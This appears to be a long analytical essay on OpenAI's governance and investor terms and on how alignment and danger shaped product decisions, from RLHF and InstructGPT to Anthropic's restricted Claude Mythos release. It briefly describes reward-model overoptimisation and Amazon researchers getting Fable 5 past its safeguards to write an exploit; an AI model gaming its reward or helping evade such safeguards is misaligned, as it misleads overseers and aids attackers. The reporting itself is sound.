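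### The promise to stop competing

Two months later OpenAI published its Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In it, OpenAI says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity and makes an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

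The promise was meant to prevent a race that left no time for safety. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival was close enough to AGI and shared its values, and companies race hardest against the rivals they trust least. OpenAI also committed itself in the same document to staying at the cutting edge, so the promise would apply only if it fell behind a rival it approved of.

This was still a real term for investors. When OpenAI began selling them shares of its profits in 2019, it told them it was willing to merge with such a project even if they got nothing.

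### A hundredfold cap

OpenAI (2019) announced the new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and investors and employees could earn only a capped return. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they invested, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch used at the time. The investor would keep all of a $200 million return, but only $1 billion of a $5 billion return, with the other $4 billion going to the nonprofit.

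In the venture fund described earlier, the one great success returned fifty times its cost, so this cap wouldn't have reduced its return. How much an investor gave up by accepting the cap depended on their beliefs about AGI. Suppose a sceptic sees a 10% chance of earning twenty times the stake and no chance of anything better. The expected return is twice the stake, with or without the cap. A believer sees the same chance, plus a 1% chance that AGI will return a thousand times the stake. Without a cap, the believer expects 12 times the stake (2 + 10). The cap reduces that by three-quarters, to 3 times the stake (2 + 1).

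Investors' acceptance of OpenAI's cap on returns is weak evidence that they feared AGI. Those who took AGI most seriously gave up the most by signing, but given their beliefs, the investment was still a good bet. The investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, also had no uncapped version to choose instead.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI gave a safety reason for capping investors' returns, saying the cap removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" by deploying something catastrophically dangerous. That makes sense for profits above the cap, but below it an investor has the same reason to hurry as any other shareholder. In 2019 OpenAI was very far below the cap.

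Other terms gave the board more direct power. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In a 2022 draft reply to Musk, Altman noted that the board could also cancel all equity "if needed for safety".

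Altman took no shares. He gave up what would have become a fortune, but he was already rich, and under these rules having no stake let him keep his vote as a director on the most important questions.

The best-known warning was in the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the subsidiary in which Microsoft invested. It stated that investors could lose everything, that the company might never make a profit, and that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. Most investment documents include risk warnings, but few mention that money itself might stop mattering. The warning also implied that OpenAI could succeed on that scale, which did not make it less attractive to investors looking for one enormously successful company.

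The profit cap changed as OpenAI became easier to fund. OpenAI negotiated later limits with each investor, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, and in 2021 Altman said the multiple was in "single digits now". But in 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap would double in about four years and grow more than tenfold in thirteen.

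### What Microsoft would lose if AGI arrived

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology. Fortune (2019) reported that the arrangement covered only technology short of AGI. Brockman said that licensing would pay for the work on AGI, and that OpenAI could refuse any license that went against its mission.

The exception suited both companies as long as they disagreed about how likely AGI was. If Microsoft's executives thought AGI was decades away, they gave up very little by excluding it, while OpenAI's founders believed they had kept what mattered most. But two companies cannot enforce such a clause without agreeing on what AGI is. Willison (2026) traces the changes in the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

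| Agreement | How the companies would know AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI would decide, using the Charter's definition | Rights to AGI |
| 2023 | OpenAI's systems could earn the early investors' maximum profits, about $100 billion | Rights to AGI |
| October 2025 | An independent panel would check OpenAI's declaration | Rights to confidential research methods, which would lapse after 2030 anyway |
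| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

The Information reported the $100 billion definition in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given investors. The definition was based on investors' returns rather than a machine's abilities. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so AGI in this sense was a long way off even if the research went well. The definition also meant that OpenAI's board could no longer declare AGI before its investors had made their money, which was the possibility that had made the clause frightening for Microsoft.

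Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, but OpenAI's regular payments to Microsoft would still stop once the panel confirmed AGI. The April 2026 amendment removed that condition. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology could do. OpenAI praised the new terms for their predictability in *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. It also gained the right to sell through other cloud companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* notes that Microsoft would now profit mainly as a large shareholder.

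The clause's end more likely reflects growing belief in AGI than a loss of faith in it. A clause about a remote event does little harm in a contract, but once people on both sides think the event could happen within a few years, nobody wants billions of dollars to depend on a disputed definition.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the CEO of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. McCauley and Toner had ties to effective altruism.

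On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim CEO. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening. Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion, heard the news only minutes before the public.

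Investors spent Saturday trying to bring Altman back. Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Thrive had not yet sent the money, and it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had backed the company since 2019, wanted Altman reinstated and promised to fund whatever he did next. He later wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication, not to malfeasance or the company's safety practices.

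That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and letting its leaders run the combined company, but the talks ended without a deal. They are the closest OpenAI has come to doing what the Charter describes, though a management crisis prompted them rather than a rival's lead.

On Sunday Altman returned to the office with a visitor's badge to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the second interim CEO in three days. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

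By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Staff quoted this as proof that the board was reckless, although investors and employees had all signed papers accepting that the mission came before their money.

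Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as CEO. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined. Altman gave up his board seat, which he regained in March 2024, and accepted an outside investigation. The share sale went ahead a few months after the agreement.

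### Did capital defeat a safety board?

Most of the evidence on why the directors removed Altman concerns his honesty. Shear said on his first day that they had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the removal, attributed it to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, though the firm reported to the new board, which had reason to want the matter closed. Sutskever gave a similar account under oath in October 2025. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying".

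But candour and safety were hard to separate at OpenAI, because the board couldn't decide whether a model was too dangerous to release if it doubted what the CEO told it. People could find that alarming without thinking a catastrophe was near. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She also said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman tried to remove her from the board after she published a paper comparing OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

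Investors' financial power largely explains why the directors lost after firing Altman, though they had not fired him to stop a dangerous AI. The investors had no votes, but they did not need them. Microsoft supplied the computers and held a licence to everything OpenAI had built, since none of it was AGI. Nadella said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, the people and the computing power to carry on. The agreements limited what investors could demand in court but did not stop an investor from hiring the whole staff.

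The directors made this easier by explaining themselves badly and giving employees no example of dishonesty. Many people who signed the letter were probably loyal to Altman or angry. The pending sale also gave them a financial reason to sign, and there is no way to tell how much each motive counted. By Monday evening signing carried little risk, because Microsoft had offered them jobs and nearly all their colleagues had signed. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what the staff believed about existential risk.

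In 2024 Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance at AI companies can't reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. Their own experience on OpenAI's board supports this, though a board with better evidence and a successor ready might have held out longer.

### The end of the caps

Investors had accepted the nonprofit's conditions in 2019, but after Altman's return, new investors began setting deadlines for removing them. Thrive led a $6.6 billion round in October 2024, in which investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, disclosed in 2025 that it would cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

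OpenAI argued that a better-funded for-profit would make the nonprofit stronger. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. A coalition of former employees, lawyers and academics called Not For Private Gain objected, and after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware the company agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge. The coalition still warned that directors of the new company would have no duty to put the charitable mission above investors' interests. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) dismissed the claims in a separate petition from civic leaders as legally baseless and an echo of arguments made by OpenAI's competitors.

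The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All shareholders now owned ordinary shares, with no cap on their returns.

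Whether the Foundation got a fair price depends, once again, on AGI. Suppose the capped investors and employees could have claimed at most $1 trillion between them, with the rest going to the nonprofit. (The real total isn't public, and this ignores the order of payment and any new shares.)

| OpenAI's eventual value | Nonprofit's part with the caps | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
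| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8 trillion |

The last row uses an estimate of what OpenAI would be worth with AGI, which the journalist Garrison Lovely derived from the economist Anton Korinek's models. The blogger thezvi quotes it in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* to show how much the nonprofit was giving away. The Foundation did well from the exchange if OpenAI becomes only a very successful company, but it gave up most of the value that the caps had reserved for humanity if OpenAI builds AGI on the scale its founders imagined.

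Part of the idea behind the caps survives in the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares later. The warrant pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the kind of outcome in which the caps would have mattered most. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but does not give its size.

### What survived

The Foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI adds conditions that are in some ways stricter than the old ones. On questions of safety and security, the company's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents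 to a change of control or of mission.

These terms keep the 2019 principle only for safety decisions. Much will depend on what the directors count as a safety question, since an early release or an enormous data centre could be described as either a business matter or a safety matter. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people supervise and run the company. The coalition Not For Private Gain thinks the outcome needs watching and has listed five signs for judging whether OpenAI takes its mission seriously.

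In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, to the safety committee. He has warned of an irreversible loss of control over AI. He can vote at the Foundation but only observe at the company.

OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The change may matter less than it seems, because the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter didn't contain the word either.

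The promise to stop competing is a more serious loss. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had left it out of a new set of principles that April. The Charter, which contains the promise, is still on the company's website, and the agreement with California requires OpenAI to publish it. Altman still fears concentrated power. He wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people "do crazy things", and that the answer was for nobody to have the ring.

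### Musk's lawsuit and the postponed flotation

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning the charity he had funded into a business to enrich themselves. He had founded a competitor, xAI, the year before. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, and he wanted both men removed and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Ruwitch (2026).

The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. This ended the case before jurors could consider whether the founders had misused his donations or broken their promises (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). OpenAI won without a ruling on whether a company can raise money as a charity on the grounds that AGI is too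 dangerous for private hands, then sell most of itself to private investors. The attorneys general had already settled that question in practice, through negotiation, seven months earlier.

The verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, had disclosed a confidential filing for a stock market listing. By late June there was talk of delay. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, described Altman as holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

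In September Altman confirmed that the listing would not happen in 2026 and gave a different reason. He told Fortune that OpenAI had a lot to do to meet "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). We can't tell from the delay which reason mattered more, because a commercial reason for waiting had been in the news for more than two months. If safety was the main reason, the delay would be evidence that OpenAI believes in the risk, since a listing brings in money and lets employees sell their shares.

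In September 2026, OpenAI was still a private company controlled by the Foundation, and Altman had ruled out a listing for the rest of the year. If it does list, the public will be able to buy ordinary shares with no cap on returns, in a company whose directors the Foundation can replace at any time.

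## Alignment and danger in product decisions, from InstructGPT to Claude Mythos

While OpenAI's founders and investors were bargaining over what would happen after AGI, its researchers were trying to fix language models that often didn't do what people asked. They solved much of this problem with a technique from alignment research, and ChatGPT grew out of that work. Fear of AI has also kept products off the market. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 each announced a model but held it back as too dangerous, and both times critics called the decision a publicity stunt.

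### Training a model on human preferences

A language model learns to predict how a text continues, but the likely continuation is often not what a user wants. When OpenAI asked GPT-3, its 2020 model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old, which were a reasonable guess at how the document would continue.

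Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes use of this in four steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many further requests, and people rank them.
3. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings.
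4. The first model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the first model towards answers that score higher.

The third step usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on *D*, A's score minus B's, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−*D*)). The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 95% if A is three points ahead. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

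The reward model only imitates human judgment, so a model trained against it for too long in the fourth step learns to produce answers that score well but that people dislike. This well-known problem is a small, harmless case of the gap between reward and intention that worries people about AGI. Developers limit the problem by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows as the model drifts from the version they had after step one.

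Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to teach machines goals that nobody could specify in code. In one demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

### What InstructGPT showed

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote many of the example answers for some 13,000 requests and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. They called the resulting models InstructGPT and asked raters to compare them with the original GPT-3 on requests from customers whose data had not been used in training.

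The raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the raters chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. This made alignment good value for a company selling access to models, because customers would prefer a small model with feedback training to one more than a hundred times its size without it.

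The experiment tested whether people liked the answers. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The models still made things up and often followed harmful instructions. The experiment also couldn't show that the method would control a system more capable than its raters, because people can't reliably rank answers they can't check.

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022. That November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained on conversations in nearly the same way. Researchers had developed RLHF, the technique used to train both, partly out of concern about advanced AI, but it helped start the commercial race to build it. This is the best example of Tallinn's complaint that safety research has often helped companies make AI more capable. Christiano still stood by the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF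 research*.

### A constitution, and customers who want one

Anthropic, where Amodei now worked, looked for a way to rely less on human raters. Bai and colleagues described its method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The developer writes a list of principles, and the model uses them to correct its own answers. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask it to criticise that answer in light of a principle, and it writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. It then rewrites the answer to advise against the idea, and the developer trains it on the new version.

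In a second stage, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices train a reward model, as human rankings did at OpenAI, though Anthropic still used people to judge helpfulness. The method is cheaper than paying raters to read unpleasant material. Outsiders can read the rules, but that doesn't show them whether the model follows the rules, because training also shapes how the model interprets a principle.

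Claude's current constitution also sets out company strategy. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the passage where Anthropic calls building a potentially dangerous technology "a calculated bet" that careful developers at the frontier are better than careless ones. Lansing regards such statements as part of the company's brand.

That brand obviously helps with business customers, who have to trust a model with their data and systems. Anthropic makes the same appeal to investors. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, it describes its legal structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing treats alignment mostly as a prosaic matter and plays down both the danger and the company's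 willingness to pay for safety. But banks and hospitals are buying prosaic alignment, so a company that wants their business has good reason to describe alignment that way.

### GPT-2 and the first accusation of hype

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing English. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations on a large scale.

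Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. News reports about an AI too dangerous to release gave OpenAI far more attention than the paper alone would have.

OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing, so withholding the full model any longer would have given little protection.

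OpenAI described its decision to withhold GPT-2 as an experiment. It argued that AI researchers needed practice at holding things back before they built something that really had to be withheld. The fear of GPT-2 is easy to laugh at now that much stronger models are available for free, but by OpenAI's reasoning the precaution could be worthwhile even if the model turned out to be harmless. The same reasoning would excuse withholding almost anything.

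### Rules for when to stop

OpenAI had improvised with GPT-2, but from 2023 the large developers wrote policies that said in advance which abilities would require which precautions. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with "AI Safety Levels" modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic had to have stronger protections ready before releasing it, and had to pause if they weren't. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in 2024.

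These policies have changed how companies release models more than whether they release them. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for biological weapons, so it released the model with extra filters and tighter security against theft. OpenAI took similar precautions that July with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web.

The companies also wrote these rules themselves and could change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the pledge to pause with published safety goals on which the company grades itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time*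 that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Kaplan may be right that one company's pause would achieve little while others continued. But a promise to pause doesn't constrain a company until competitors are ahead, or about to be, so Anthropic dropped its promise when it had begun to matter. An outside summary of the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, notes that the policy relies less on fixed thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. One remaining threshold is for AI that could compress two years of progress in AI research into one.

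Executives can still decide to wait without a rule, as Amodei did in November 2026 when he delayed training Anthropic's next model. In April, about two months after giving up the pledge, the company had also withheld Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. According to the same summary, the policy did not require this. The decision rested on a separate judgment about hacking.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

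The public first heard of Mythos in March 2026, when Fortune found draft blog posts about the model in a data store that Anthropic had left open. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the leak to human error and a misconfigured publishing system. It also quotes a draft's warning of models that would find and exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

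Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

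The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model.

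These networks had no defenders watching them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. But the institute later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the first in 3 of 10, as the original Mythos had.

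### Who could use it

Anthropic said it did not release the model generally because of its "large increase in capabilities". Instead, it set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Access widened over the following months, with one sharp interruption.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access |
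|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and over 40 other organisations gain Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries join |
| 9 June | The public gains Fable 5, a newer model with safeguards; a few Glasswing partners gain Mythos 5, the same model with fewer |
| 12 June | Everyone loses Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
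| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | The public regains Fable 5 |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, and Glasswing members move to one of them |

The organizations that joined in June included power, water and health care providers. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had access too.

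In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Experts checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos had rated as serious. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

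Repairs were much slower. Open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked it to send fewer reports because they couldn't keep up. This is a good argument for holding such a model back, since a general release would let attackers find the same flaws before maintainers had fixed them. It is also an argument for holding it back longer than Anthropic did, because eighteen days after that update the public could use Fable 5, and only the safeguards kept users from the full capabilities of a model even more capable than Mythos Preview.

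In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Those safeguards were probably almost finished when the post went up, in which case the post was misleading. If they were not, Anthropic lowered its standard within a week.

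### What the restriction cost, and what it earned

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Its revenue was then running at $30 billion a year, according to *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, $100 million is about 30 hours of sales. The free use cost Anthropic less than that, because the $100 million is based on the prices it charges customers.

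Anthropic may have given up far more in sales. At that rate, it took in about $5 billion in the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. If a general release would have raised sales by a tenth, waiting cost the company about $500 million.

But Anthropic may not have been able to sell the model widely. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared the worry about misuse but thought Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to serve so large a model to everyone. Even in July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after a week Anthropic charged extra for it. If computing power was short, selling Mythos widely would have left less for customers of other models, and Anthropic gave up much less than $500 million by holding it back.

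A chip shortage doesn't fully explain Anthropic's decision, because a company that was only short of chips would have raised the price until demand fell and sold to whoever paid most. Anthropic instead restricted the model to defensive work and gave some of its scarce computing power to maintainers of free software. Still, the sacrifice is less clear than Tallinn's praise for the delay suggests.

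The restriction also helped Anthropic commercially. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Nolan that working closely with a few large companies "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world," who help decide which AI products their companies buy. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing members would pay roughly five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model. By late May Anthropic was also selling Claude Security, a tool that uses the company's publicly available models to scan customers' code for flaws.

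### The government takes the warning seriously

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

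The trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites media reports that Amazon told the White House about this, and some that it told Anthropic first. Amazon may have been alarmed, but one analyst pointed out to her that it also sells competing models.

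Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and said other public models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one working exploit, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but dozens of security executives agreed in an open letter that the ability was a normal feature of any model that writes secure code.

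The two sides settled on 30 June. Anthropic added a filter that stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised government testers early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, whereas researchers use the word to mean alignment with developers and users.

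The models had been offline for 19 days. Anthropic was trying to win banks, airlines and other regulated businesses as customers through two large consulting companies, and such customers don't like a supplier whose product can suddenly become unavailable. The Pentagon had already stopped working with Anthropic in March, after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Investors now had to ask whether Anthropic was still worth nearly $1 trillion if the government could shut off its main product. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg they should have expected it, since anyone who builds something powerful enough to frighten people will attract the government's interest.

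### Is fear a form of marketing?

Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes Altman telling the podcaster Ashlee Vance that the model's restricted release was "clearly incredible marketing." He compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on you, and offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." Other critics say AI companies exaggerate danger to get regulations that hurt smaller competitors.

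Altman's record makes this an awkward criticism for him to make, though it doesn't make him wrong about Anthropic. OpenAI held back GPT-2. In 2015, while he was helping to found the company, he said publicly that AI would probably end the world, though people would build some great companies first. In the month he mocked Anthropic, OpenAI was planning its own restricted release of a product with advanced hacking abilities, according to Nolan.

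The word "marketing" covers two accusations. The first is that Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do. The British tests and Mozilla's 271 repairs rebut most of that, though they don't show how the model would perform against well-defended networks. The second is that the company talks about danger in order to sell, which it could do even with accurate warnings.

If a company's warnings are meant to sell, it should issue them when it needs money or customers, tone them down when they start to hurt it, and aim them at people who might buy, invest or apply for a job. It also shouldn't give up more for them than it can expect to get back.

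OpenAI gave away the full GPT-2 model in November, which is evidence against the suspicion that it publicized the model to raise money. The suspicion comes from the timing. OpenAI announced the model 25 days before it announced the capped-profit company that would raise money from investors, and Microsoft's first billion dollars arrived in July. But a company that wanted to profit from GPT-2's reputation could have kept the model secret and sold access, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 the following year, when it gave both commercial and safety reasons.

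The public first heard of Mythos through a leak, so Anthropic didn't choose the timing unless the leak was deliberate. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced the model in April, but that was true for much of 2026, so almost any date would have looked convenient. Its change of tone in June fits the accusation better. In April, Anthropic stressed how far its model surpassed others at hacking. After the government acted on that kind of fear, the company stressed how ordinary Fable's reported abilities were. The two positions are consistent, because Fable had safeguards and Mythos Preview was available only to selected users, but both also suited the company.

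OpenAI had no commercial product in early 2019, so its warning about GPT-2 can't have been meant for customers, though it could have impressed investors and recruits. Many of the people Anthropic warned about Mythos were people it hoped to sell to. But Anthropic also reported flaws to unpaid volunteers, who have little money to spend, and briefed US officials, whom a cynical marketer would be careful about frightening because they can take the product off the market.

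Cost to the company should be the most telling test, but GPT-2 is weak evidence because OpenAI gave up no sales, and Mythos Preview is ambiguous because of the computing shortage. The best evidence is a rule Anthropic introduced with Fable 5, which required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that this carried "real costs for us with customers", and Mowshowitz lists the rule among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter, in which revenue grew by "only" 45% over three months. Few people outside Anthropic's customers will have heard of the rule, so it had almost no publicity value. It also came before the June order, though Anthropic may already have wanted to avoid trouble with the government.

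That is decent evidence that Anthropic takes misuse seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone there expects AI to cause extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic said they withheld GPT-2 and Mythos Preview because people could misuse them, and a company could fear hackers while dismissing uncontrollable AI as science fiction.

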